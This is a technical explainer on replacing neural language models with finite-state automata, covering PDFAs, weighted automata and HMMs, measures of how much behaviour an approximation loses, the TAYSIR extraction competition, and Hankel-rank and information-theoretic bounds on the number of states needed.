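# Approximating neural language models with finite-state machines: how much behaviour is lost

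## What it means to replace a language model with a finite-state machine

A finite-state approximation of a neural language model is a machine with a fixed set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them that generates roughly the same text as the network. People build these machines because a program can examine every state and transition, whereas a network has too many possible inputs to examine them all. A machine small enough to examine this way behaves differently from the network, and the size of the difference depends on how the builder chooses the states and how many there are.

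### Tokens, contexts and states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the text. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The source model is the network being approximated, and the automaton is the finite-state machine that replaces it.

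The probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is the easiest automaton to read. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) defines a PDFA as having a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. A table gives the next state for each pair of state and token, and each state has a next-token distribution. Every context therefore leads to exactly one state, and all contexts that lead to the same state get the same predictions.

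A PDFA with two states can track whether a quotation is open. Suppose the vocabulary has only an ordinary word, a quotation mark and the end-of-text token. The machine starts in the state Outside, where a word has probability 0.6, a quotation mark 0.2 and the end 0.2. In the state Inside, a word has probability 0.7, a quotation mark 0.3 and the end 0. A word doesn't change the state, and a quotation mark switches it to the other one. Take the string "word, mark, word, mark, end". The machine is Outside for the first two tokens, Inside for the next two and Outside again for the end, so the string has probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00504.

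We can also use the same table to calculate probabilities over infinitely many strings, such as the probability that the machine writes a text with no quotation mark. Such a text consists of n words followed by the end, and its probability is 0.6ⁿ × 0.2. Summing over every n from zero upwards gives 0.2 / (1 − 0.6), or exactly one half. With a neural network instead of the table, we would have to estimate this probability by sampling texts and counting those without quotation marks.

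An n-gram model, which predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, is a PDFA whose states are the possible runs of n − 1 tokens. When the machine reads a token, it moves to the state given by dropping the oldest token and adding the new one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), university course notes, gives an example of a bigram model (n = 2) with the words "large", "language" and "models". "Large" opens a text with probability 0.4, "language" follows "large" with probability 0.4, "models" follows "language" with probability 0.4, and the text ends after "models" with probability 0.5. The sentence "large language models" therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.032.

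Unlike the two-state machine, an n-gram model cannot distinguish inside from outside once a quotation runs longer than n − 1 words, because the opening mark is no longer part of its state. It also needs many more states. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model that looks back only two tokens has about 2.5 billion possible states. Engineers avoid most of them with failure transitions. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (Suresh, Roark and colleagues, 2021) describes these as moves that the automaton makes only when no transition matches the next token. A state for a rare pair of words can then list the few continuations that matter and fall back on the state for the last word alone for everything else.

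### Automata with several paths for one string

In a PDFA each string follows one path. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) may have several transitions with the same token out of the same state, and so several paths for one string. Each path has a weight, the product of an initial weight, the weights of its transitions and a final weight. The score of the string is the sum over its paths. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* also writes the transitions as one matrix per token, T(a), whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of moving from state i to state j on token a. With the initial weights in a row vector λ and the final weights in a column vector ρ, the score of a string y₁…yₙ is

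λ · T(y₁) · T(y₂) ⋯ T(yₙ) · ρ.

The total score of all strings, an infinite sum, can also be computed with matrices. If T is the sum of all the token matrices, the total is λ(I − T)⁻¹ρ, where I is the identity matrix, as long as the powers of T shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. Inverting I − T takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, so this is practical only for fairly small automata.

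The definition of a WFA allows negative weights, so an automaton fitted by linear algebra can give some strings a negative "probability". This is one reason Weiss and colleagues prefer PDFAs. Another is speed, since a PDFA needs one table lookup per token, while a WFA needs a matrix multiplication.

The weights in a hidden Markov model (HMM) are probabilities, so they cannot be negative. In the version that *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses, entry (i, j) of the matrix for token x is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. HMMs and weighted finite automata (WFAs) with such probabilities are the same machines in different notation, and according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), one can convert either into the other in polynomial time.

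In an HMM, unlike in a PDFA, the tokens do not reveal the current state. After each token, an observer can only update a distribution over the states, often called a belief. This makes an HMM more powerful than its state count suggests. Every non-deterministic finite automaton without probabilities has a deterministic equivalent with finitely many states, but *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that not every HMM has one.

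Two states are enough to see why. From state A the machine always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. From B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal chance. A 0 reveals that the machine is in A. After a 0 and then n ones, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the probability that the next token is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)): 0, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, never the same value twice. A PDFA would need a separate state for every n. (So it means little to say that an HMM with 4,096 states is "smaller" than a PDFA with 10,000.)

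### An exact copy exists, and is useless

Any language model with a fixed context window is already a finite-state machine. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, construct the machine with one state for every sequence of tokens that fits in the window. Each new token leads to the state for the extended sequence, which drops its oldest token if the window was already full. The probability of each transition is the probability the source model gives the new token. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves the equivalence for a model that picks each next token deterministically, with the same one-to-one match between contexts and states.

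With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of C tokens, the machine has V + V² + … + V^C states, which is about V^C. When V and C are very small, one can write down the whole machine. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 binary digits, with a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. They prompted the network with each context and filled in the complete 14 × 14 transition table.

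For GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, V^C is about 10^4,814. Zekri and colleagues similarly estimate that its successor, GPT-3, has about 10^9,632 transitions with non-zero probability, whereas OpenAI trained it on 5 × 10^11 tokens. Later models have longer windows, so their exponents are larger. Even with unlimited storage, the table would not explain the network's behaviour, because each state is just a context and the only way to fill in its row is to run the network on that context.

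Most of those contexts are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many for a practical machine. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts at roughly V × b^(C−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given context. This is far below V^C, but even if only two tokens could follow each context, GPT-2 would have more than 10^312 meaningful contexts.

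Recurrent networks, the main kind of language model before transformers, carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one token to the next instead of using a window. In theory the hidden state can take unboundedly many values, but on a real computer the number is finite. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) proves that the simplest recurrent networks, whose units are either on or off, define exactly the same distributions as PDFAs. Such a network with D units has up to 2^D hidden states, so 1,000 units allow about 10^301.

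### What a merger erases

A usable automaton must therefore put many contexts into one state. Having fewer states makes it easier to read, search and store, but each merger erases a distinction that the source model may have used. Suppose the source model gives a closing quotation mark probability 0.9 after one context and 0.1 after another. If a PDFA puts both contexts in the same state, it stores one probability for both, which must be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

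Merging two contexts into one state can also cause errors several tokens later. The next state depends only on the current state and the token, so merged contexts stay merged through every continuation. For example, a source model might give nearly the same next-token probabilities after "My sister told me that" and "My brother told me that", but it would give quite different probabilities to "she" and "he" several tokens later. An automaton that merged the two contexts cannot reproduce this difference because it has no record of which sentence it is in. Merging loses nothing only if the source model makes the same predictions for both contexts after every possible continuation.

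WFAs and HMMs also lose information, though less visibly. They summarise a context as a vector with one number per state, so contexts need not fall into separate bins, but any difference that would need more dimensions is still lost. A good small automaton is still possible, because the source model may not use most of the distinctions that its window allows. How many it uses has to be measured, since theory provides only some lower bounds.

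### Why people want the small machine

One reason to replace a language model with a PDFA is that a PDFA lists its states and transitions, so a reader can trace how it reached a prediction. State machines can also help explain AI agents, which are language models that act in many steps with tools. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines from records of what agents did and uses them to predict failures and stop bad runs early. Each machine takes milliseconds to build. These machines describe the order of an agent's steps but do not model the token probabilities of the underlying language model.

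To verify by testing alone that a model never produces a certain kind of output, a tester would have to check every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the worst case a tester who sees only inputs and outputs needs about as many queries as there are inputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are around 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. Automata permit symbolic methods that cover all strings together, but converting the model into an automaton is hard. The paper's proposed conversion handles a single attention layer (attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens), and the computing resources it needs grow exponentially with text length. Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real transformer.

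In guided generation, the automaton works alongside the source model. Suppose a user wants a sentence containing the word "lighthouse". The source model can give probabilities for the next token, but the probability that "lighthouse" will appear later is a sum over all continuations, which is intractable for the network and easy for an HMM. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes GeLaTo and Ctrl-G as systems that train an HMM on text sampled from the language model. At each step, they multiply the language model's probability for a candidate token by the HMM's probability that the constraint will be met if that token comes next. *Norm-Q* (2025) reports a Ctrl-G setup in which the HMM has 4,096 states and 223 million parameters, compared with 774 million parameters for its source model, GPT-2 Large. "Small" here refers to the number of states, since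 most of the HMM's parameters store 50,257 token probabilities for each state.

Another reason to use a WFA is speed on small devices. Phone keyboards need immediate predictions that use little memory, and many already use WFAs. Suresh, Roark and colleagues describe a method in which phones jointly train a recurrent network without sending anyone's typing to a central server. The server then converts the network into a WFA and sends it to the phones.

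These uses tolerate very different errors. A keyboard maker can accept an automaton that is wrong about rare phrases. In guided generation, the network still influences every word, so a poor HMM mostly just makes the guidance worse. The purpose of verification may be to check a rare string, and if the automaton gets that string wrong, the conclusion can be invalid.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

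Researchers were extracting finite-state machines from neural networks before large language models existed. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to distinguish strings that obey a simple grammar from strings that do not, then clustered the hidden states and derived the rules from the clusters. *State-space partition methods* describes an early way of grouping hidden states, which divides each dimension into q equal parts and treats each resulting box as one state of the machine. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, also extracted deterministic automata by clustering.

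The grammar that Giles and colleagues extracted from a network often classified new strings better than the network did, probably because a finite-state grammar had generated the strings and rounding the hidden states removed noise. Natural language is not guaranteed to come from such a grammar. Even if an automaton does better than its source model at a task, it has not reproduced the model's behaviour.

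Researchers then moved from accepting or rejecting strings to predicting them. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted state machines from a network trained on language prediction, and other groups fitted n-gram models to text sampled from recurrent networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a method that builds a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) by querying a language model for its probabilities. The method works on any language model, including transformers, but they remark that the analogy with a PDFA does not hold for transformers. A recurrent network, like a PDFA, passes one state from token to token, whereas a transformer processes the whole window at every step and has no single state for an automaton to copy.

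Some recent work on transformers therefore extracts a different kind of model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers short programs from networks trained on one synthetic task each. The programs are written in a language designed to mirror the transformer's operations. It is still unknown whether this method extends to language models, which learn many tasks at once.

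## Choosing a measure of how much is lost

How much behaviour an automaton loses depends on the measure. Some measures compare the two machines' decisions, such as which token each ranks highest, and others compare the probabilities they assign. All of them measure fidelity, which is how closely the automaton matches the source model, not how well either machine does its task.

### A source model with a two-step memory

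An invented source model with only two tokens, a and b, shows how far the measures can diverge. Each of the first two tokens is independently a or b with equal probability. After that, the model repeats the token from two steps back with probability 0.9 and otherwise writes the other token. After "ab" the next token is probably a, and after "bb" it is probably b. The model never stops generating text, so comparisons of whole strings use the first ten or hundred tokens.

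Suppose the automaton has only two states, one for each possible last token. The builder sets its probabilities by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in the source model's text. The pairs aa, ab, ba and bb are equally common, because the tokens in odd positions have no effect on those in even positions. The builder therefore gives a and b probability 0.5 each in both states. The automaton reproduces the frequency of every pair exactly, but it chooses between a and b with equal probability regardless of the earlier tokens.

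### Measures based on decisions

Accept/reject agreement is the share of test strings that both machines accept or both reject. It suits networks that classify strings, but a language model first needs a rule that turns its probabilities into accept or reject decisions. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) defines a cut-point rule, which accepts a string if its probability is at least c. Agreement depends heavily on the rule. If a machine accepts every string to which it gives a non-zero probability, the coin toss agrees with the example source on every string. If each token must have a probability of at least 0.2, the source rejects any string that breaks the pattern even once, while the coin toss still accepts everything. On ten-token strings generated by the source, agreement then falls to 43%, the share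 that keep the pattern throughout (0.9⁸).

Agreement can also be high simply because the network gives one answer more often than the other. In the 2023 TAYSIR competition, teams extracted simple models from trained networks, including a network that classified proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine et al., 2023) reports that the team's best entry for this network was a machine that rejects every string, which agreed with the network on 67% of the hidden test strings. According to *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert et al., 2023), none of the leading entries beat that figure by more than 0.03 percentage points.

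Top-1 agreement is how often both machines give their highest probability to the same next token. Weiss and colleagues instead report how often they disagree, and call it the word error rate (WER). In speech recognition, WER means the number of word corrections a transcript needs, relative to its length. In the example, the automaton's two tokens tie, and it matches the source half the time, the same as chance, however one breaks the tie. Top-1 agreement doesn't measure how much probability each machine gives its top token, and it counts a swap of two almost equally likely tokens as a full error.

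Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is more lenient about such swaps. It takes the automaton's k highest-ranked tokens and adds up the source model's probabilities for them, dividing the probability at rank n by log₂(n + 1). It then divides the total by what the source model's own ranking would earn, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With k = 2, the coin toss scores 1 when its order happens to be right. When the order is wrong, it scores

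(0.1 + 0.9/1.585) / (0.9 + 0.1/1.585) ≈ 0.69.

The average is 0.85, a respectable score for an automaton that has captured nothing.

NDCG was also high for some poor approximations of recurrent networks. For one network with a 20-token vocabulary, Weiss and colleagues obtained an automaton with a single state, which makes the same prediction after every context. Its NDCG was 0.891, although its top token differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. Another network had learned a language that depends on whether the counts of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. No n-gram model can track those counts, but a 6-gram model still had an NDCG of 0.991, with a WER of 18.9%.

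### Measures based on probabilities

The largest per-token difference is the biggest gap between the probabilities the two machines assign to any one next token. Weiss and colleagues use it as a tolerance while building the automaton, treating two predictions as equal if no token's probability differs by more than t. Their algorithm accepted the single-state machine at t = 0.1. At t = 0.05, with some other settings also changed, it produced an automaton with 152 states and a WER of 9.3%.

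They call this measure total variation distance, but that term usually means the largest difference in the probability of any event, where an event can be a whole set of tokens or strings. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences. Agarwal and colleagues use the full sum, known as the ℓ1 distance, so their figures are twice as large. The largest per-token difference and the total variation distance are the same when there are only two tokens (0.4 in the example), but they can differ greatly when the vocabulary is large. If the source model spreads its probability evenly over 500 tokens and the automaton spreads it over 500 others, no token's probability differs by more than 0.002, but the total variation distance is 1.

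Total variation distance also applies to whole strings, where it bounds the error in any probability calculated from the automaton, such as the chance that a text contains no quotation mark. But the distance grows with length, from 0.82 for the first ten tokens in the example to above 0.9999 for the first hundred. Almost any imperfect automaton will score close to 1 on long texts, so the measure no longer separates good automata from bad ones.

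KL divergence keeps growing instead of levelling off. It is the average, over text from the source model, of the logarithm of the source's probability divided by the automaton's. For one token in the example it is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.531 bits.

Perplexity expresses log-loss as a number of equally likely choices. On its own text, the source has a log-loss of 0.469 bits per token and a perplexity of 2^0.469, or 1.38. The automaton has a log-loss of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2. The ratio of the two perplexities is 2^0.531, and on text from the source, the exponent is the KL divergence in bits per token. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 28.9 is therefore the same loss per token as a rise from 1.38 to 2, because the ratio is the same.

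A different automaton for the same source predicts the same most likely next token as the source but gives it the wrong probability. It has four states, enough to record the last two tokens, but it repeats the token from two steps back with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9.

| Measure | Exact copy | Coin toss, 2 states | Repeats with probability 0.6, 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 100% | 50% | 100% |
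| NDCG, k = 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Largest per-token difference | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total variation, next token | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total variation, first ten tokens | 0 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence per token | 0 | 0.531 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Perplexity | 1.38 | 2 | 1.74 |

The four-state automaton makes every decision correctly but would still generate noticeably different text. It is perfect for finding the most likely next token but poor for estimating how often a pattern appears.

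### From whole strings to single tokens

Nobody can sum over every string a language model might write, but the KL divergence between two models of whole strings splits into losses on single tokens. Suresh and colleagues give a full proof. Write p for the source model's probabilities and q for the automaton's. The divergence is

D = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where x runs over all complete strings. The probability of a string is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

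The next step is to collect the terms that share a context c and a next token y. Many strings begin with c followed by y, but the probabilities of all the ways to finish them add up to 1, provided that the source model always ends its text eventually. The endings therefore drop out:

D = Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y|c) log [p(y|c)/q(y|c)],

where p(c) is the probability that a text begins with c. Each machine's prediction depends only on its current state, so all contexts that lead to the same source state s and automaton state r contribute the same inner sum. Grouping them gives

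D = Σ_s Σ_r γ(s, r) × KL(s, r).

Here KL(s, r) is the divergence between the two next-token distributions. The weight γ(s, r) is the expected number of times per text that the source is in s while the automaton is in r, so it can exceed 1. If the source is a network with no finite list of states, each context counts as a separate state.

In the example, the source has four states (aa, ab, ba and bb), but the automaton's state depends only on the last token. The automaton therefore merges aa with ba and ab with bb, and the best probability it can store in each state is 0.5. Four pairs of source state and automaton state occur, each at a quarter of the positions, and the loss is 0.531 bits for each pair. Splitting each automaton state in two removes the whole loss.

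The formula also shows where an automaton loses most. Rare errors add little to the total. A pair of states that occurs once in 10,000 texts and loses 5 bits each time adds only 0.0005 bits per text. Since the weights γ do not depend on the automaton's probabilities, KL is also convenient to minimise when fitting those probabilities with the set of states held fixed.

To estimate the divergence for a real network, one can sample texts from it, run the automaton on the same texts and average the per-token losses. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) instead uses networks to approximate random automata with 16 to 32 states. An automaton's entropy, which is the lowest average log-loss any model can achieve on its texts, can be calculated exactly. Subtracting it from the network's measured log-loss gives the divergence.

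### One missing transition

If the automaton gives probability zero to a token that the source model sometimes writes, the ratio p/q has a zero in the denominator and the KL divergence is infinite. KL is finite only if the automaton accepts every string the source can produce. This condition is demanding because neural language models usually compute their output with a softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability. An automaton that lacks a transition needed for one in a million of the source's texts has infinite KL divergence, even if the total variation distance is only a millionth.

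Builders avoid the problem with failure transitions or by replacing zero probabilities with a small positive number, called a floor. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ when scoring networks against a known grammar. The choice of floor affects the result. If a token has probability 0.001 in some state of the source and the automaton gives it zero probability, the token adds 0.023 bits per visit to that state with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, and 0.007 bits with a floor of 10⁻⁵.

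By comparison, the divergence rises very little when the automaton generates strings that the source would not. Suppose an automaton generates gibberish half the time and otherwise copies the source perfectly. It gives each of the source's strings at least half the right probability, so the divergence is at most 1 bit per text. For a thousand-token text, that is at most 0.001 bits per token, which looks excellent, but the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole strings would be about 0.5. It is therefore worth reading text generated by the automaton as well as scoring the automaton on text from the source.

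### Fidelity and accuracy

An automaton can match a network closely even if the network is a bad model of its language. The TAYSIR organisers measured error against each network's output, even when they had the correct answers. The competition's language-modelling networks ranked the actual next token first only 15% to 45% of the time, so a perfect copy would have been wrong just as often. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities can have low accuracy, because when a grammar allows several continuations, the most probable token is often not the one that comes next.

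An automaton may also be better at the task than its source, as the grammars that Giles and colleagues extracted often were. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, extracted an 18-state automaton from a recurrent network in the competition. It disagreed with the network on only two in 100,000 hidden test strings. More intensive testing then turned up many disagreements, and accounting for them made the automaton much larger. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that a finite-state language had generated the training data and that the network had learned it imperfectly. If so, the small automaton may be closer to the language, while the larger one is closer to the network. Someone who wants to know what the network will do needs the larger one. (Mayr and colleagues entered an automaton with just two states for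 the same network, and it disagreed on one string in 100,000.)

### Which strings to test on

Most measures average over a set of test strings, so the choice of strings can change the result. Sampling from the source model weights each error by how often it would occur in that model's output, as KL divergence requires. Weiss and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each network to calculate the WER. While building the automaton, they also sampled from it, which helps reveal strings that it generates too often.

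However, samples contain few rare strings, so *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* tests on all strings up to a certain length, weighted by their true probabilities. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) disputes a claim that a neural network generalises as well as a Bayesian learner. The original comparison used the 25 most frequent strings in each language. The comment instead tests the network on every string of n a's followed by n b's, for n from 1 to 1,000, and concludes that it does not match the Bayesian learner.

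Human text is the natural choice if people will supply the prompts, since it contains contexts that the source model would rarely produce itself. But on human text, the log-loss gap between automaton and source is no longer a KL divergence, and it can even be negative. In the two-token example, the source is confidently wrong half the time on random strings of a's and b's and has a perplexity of 3.33, while the coin-toss automaton has a perplexity of 2. The automaton scores better despite imitating the source poorly, because this test measures accuracy on random strings. To measure fidelity on human text, one can use the text only to supply contexts and compare the next-token distributions of the automaton and the source after each one.

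Networks trained on small artificial languages were usually tested on uniformly random strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* points out that such a test gives "I am happy" no more weight than "Be to tree". With a real vocabulary, nearly every test string would be gibberish. Valid strings can be rare even with a binary alphabet. One standard test language contains only strings of 1s, so just one of the roughly four million 22-digit binary strings belongs to it, and a machine that rejects everything would pass almost any random test at that length. The thesis proposes using a reference language model to decide how much weight each string gets.

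Tests should also include longer strings than those used to build the automaton, because an automaton may fit the short ones without capturing the rule behind them. If two deterministic accept/reject automata with k states each differ at all, they differ on some string of at most 2k − 1 tokens, so the tests need not be longer than that. A tester who doesn't know how many states a network effectively has cannot apply this limit.

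Mayr and colleagues tried several ways of generating test strings in the competition. For the language-modelling networks, the best results usually came from strings of random tokens, with lengths matched to those in the validation data. Even so, the error on the validation strings was a poor guide to the error on the hidden test strings. For one network, the error rose from 0.0001 to 0.38, and for another it fell from about 6,000 to 0.009.

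### What a computer can calculate exactly

Samples can miss a difference, so an exact calculation would be better. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can decide, for every PDFA and every recurrent network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), whether the two give the same probability to every string. Their proof uses a single token, a, and a one-state PDFA that at each step either writes another a or stops, with equal probability. For any computer program, one can construct a network that simulates the program and gives the same even odds until the program halts, when the odds change. The network is equivalent to the PDFA exactly if the program never halts. A general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two either, because the distance would be zero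 only if they were equivalent.

This proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. On a real computer, a network has finitely many internal states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle but would usually take far too long.

If the network's string probabilities sum to 1, a program can answer a weaker question, whether any string's probability differs between the two machines by more than c. If c is 0.01, the program can list strings until it either finds such a gap or has covered at least 99% of the probability under both machines. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most 1% under either machine, so the difference cannot exceed 1%. The answer is almost useless for long texts. In the two-token example, no string of a hundred tokens differs in probability by more than 0.00001, although the total variation distance is nearly 1.

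Limiting the length of the strings makes the search finite, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the bounded problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. This holds even for networks that store each number in only two bits, and they argue that it extends to LSTMs and GRUs, the most common recurrent networks in practice. The network in the proof ignores its context, so the difficulty comes from the automaton, which has several paths for each string. The proof therefore does not cover PDFAs.

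In later slides, *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2021) state that equivalence remains undecidable even for ReLU networks whose probabilities sum to 1. This is compatible with the search for gaps larger than c, because a program can rule out gaps above any chosen size but can never finish checking every size. In practice testers rely on samples, and how many they need is a question in statistical identity testing, the subject of *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025).

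### Scoring error and simplicity together

A large enough automaton can match any finite set of test strings, so a low error means little unless the automaton is also small. TAYSIR combined the two in one score, where lower is better:

score = ½ × C × error + ¼ × memory ratio + ¼ × time ratio.

The ratios compare the submitted model's memory and processor time with the network's. The competition had 11 networks that classify strings and 10 language models. More than 40 teams registered, and seven of them submitted over 700 models in total. For the classifiers, C was 1 and the error was the share of strings on which the submitted model and the network disagreed. Ten percentage points of error therefore worsened the score as much as a rise of 0.2 in the memory ratio.

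The memory term did not work as intended. On the organisers' system, even an empty model that always gave the same answer took up 120 MB, and this overhead varied with the versions of the software libraries. Muškardin and colleagues calculate that an automaton with 1,000 states and ten tokens needs only 37 kB. For six of the classifiers, the leading entries made almost no errors, so memory use decided the ranking. On one of them, three teams made no errors, and the winner used 93 MB against 120 and 121 MB for the others. Differences of this size reflect the software libraries more than the automata.

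TAYSIR's competition page, *Transformers+RNN*, defines the error for language models as the mean squared difference between the probabilities that the two models give to each test string. String probabilities are tiny, so the organisers multiplied the result by a large constant, a million according to Mayr and colleagues. That constant is too small for long strings. On hundred-token texts from the two-token source, the coin toss would have an expected error of about 0.0000000025 even after multiplication, which is practically a perfect score.

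Muškardin and colleagues won nine of the ten language-modelling tasks with automata that are not language models. They sorted the network's outputs on the validation strings, split them into 10 to 200 equal-sized groups and had each state return the average of one group. The automata had 55 to 1,412 states and very low errors. But they return one number for a whole string and contain no next-token distributions, so they cannot generate text, and their numbers for all strings need not add up to 1.

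## Estimating how many states are needed

The number of states an automaton needs depends on how much loss is acceptable. For WFAs, a theorem gives the number needed to match the source model exactly. For approximate copies, there are lower bounds, which rule out automata below a certain size, and measurements of how simple the source model's predictions are. Neither establishes how many states would be enough for a large language model.

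### The rank of the Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a language model has a row for every possible beginning u and a column for every possible ending v, and each entry is the probability of the joined string uv. The matrix is infinite, and the probability of a string of n tokens appears in it n + 1 times, once for each place the string can be cut. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. Some WFA computes the model's probabilities if and only if this rank is finite, and the smallest such WFA has exactly as many states as the rank. Balle, Carreras and colleagues (2013), in *Spectral learning of weighted automata*, credit this theorem to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974).

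One direction of the proof shows that the Hankel matrix of a WFA with d states has rank at most d. The WFA's score for uv is λ · T(u) · T(v) · ρ, where T(u) is the product of the matrices for the tokens in u. Here λ · T(u) is a list of d numbers that depends only on the beginning u, and T(v) · ρ is a list of d numbers that depends only on the ending v. Every row of the Hankel matrix is therefore a combination of the same d rows.

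Conversely, *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) shows how to turn any such split of the matrix back into a WFA. The lists for the empty beginning and the empty ending become the initial and final weights. Each token's matrix turns the list for u into the list for u followed by that token.

The two-state machine that tracks quotation marks has rank 2, which a small corner of its Hankel matrix is enough to show.

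| Beginning | Empty ending | Ending "mark" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.2 | 0 |
| "mark" | 0 | 0.012 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so no WFA with a single state can compute these probabilities. The empty beginning and the beginning "word" both lead to the state Outside, so the row for "word" is 0.6 times the row for the empty beginning and does not increase the number of states needed.

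In a PDFA, all beginnings that lead to the same state have proportional rows, so the smallest PDFA needs one state for each group of proportional rows. A WFA can need fewer states because it can also mix rows. The two-state HMM from the first section, whose probability of a 0 runs through 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, has infinitely many groups of proportional rows, but every row is a mixture of the same two. (Because this HMM never stops, the entries have to be the probabilities that a text begins with uv. Balle and colleagues prove that this change does not affect the rank for machines that do stop.) An HMM is a WFA with restricted weights, so it needs at least as many states as the rank and sometimes more.

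The theorem is about exact equality, so tiny changes to the probabilities can raise the rank from 2 to infinity without visibly affecting the text. An approximate count of states has to ignore small contributions to the matrix, which is also the idea behind the procedure for shrinking a WFA.

### What recurrent networks can represent

Svete and Cotterell's proof that simple recurrent networks are equivalent to PDFAs assumes that each unit outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. The part of the proof that converts a network into an automaton requires only that the network have a finite number of hidden states, so it also covers any recurrent network that runs on a computer with limited numerical precision. The argument fails for recurrent networks with unlimited precision because they can perform computations that no finite-state machine can.

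PDFAs are only a subclass of probabilistic finite-state automata, so on/off networks cannot represent every HMM. For example, they cannot represent the two-state HMM from the first section, because it makes infinitely many different predictions.

Svete and Cotterell adapt Marvin Minsky's 1954 construction to turn a PDFA with N states and V tokens into a network. The network has N × V units, one for each pair of a state and the token that led to it, and exactly one unit is on at a time. A unit switches on if the latest token is its token and leads from the previous state to its state. Its output weights are the log-probabilities of the next tokens in that state.

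Svete and Cotterell prove that some PDFAs with N states need a number of units proportional to N, even though D on/off units have 2^D possible hidden states. This is because each state of a PDFA can have a next-token distribution unrelated to the others, whereas a network computes all its distributions from one shared output matrix. The states of the enormous PDFA implicit in a network are therefore closely related, and we cannot tell from the network's size how many of them a good approximation must keep distinct.

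### How much information fits through a state

A bound from information theory also applies to approximate copies. Cut a text after a fixed number of tokens, or at any point that the tokens so far identify, such as the first b. Let X be the part before the cut and Y the continuation. Their mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y. Now suppose that a PDFA or HMM with d states generates the text, and let S be its state at the cut. The continuation depends on the past only through S, so the past cannot reveal more about the continuation than S does:

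I(X; Y) ≤ I(S; Y) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ d.

H(S) is the entropy of the state, which is largest when all d states are equally likely. An automaton with 4,096 states can therefore carry at most 12 bits from the past to the continuation.

The bound also holds for a WFA with negative weights, even though it has no random state S. Dividing each joint probability P(x, y) by √(P(x)P(y)) gives a matrix of rank at most d, and none of its singular values (which measure the strength of its independent patterns) exceeds 1. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, so it is at most d. The mutual information is an average of logarithms, which is never more than the logarithm of the average. Here that average is the sum of squared entries, so the mutual information is at most log d.

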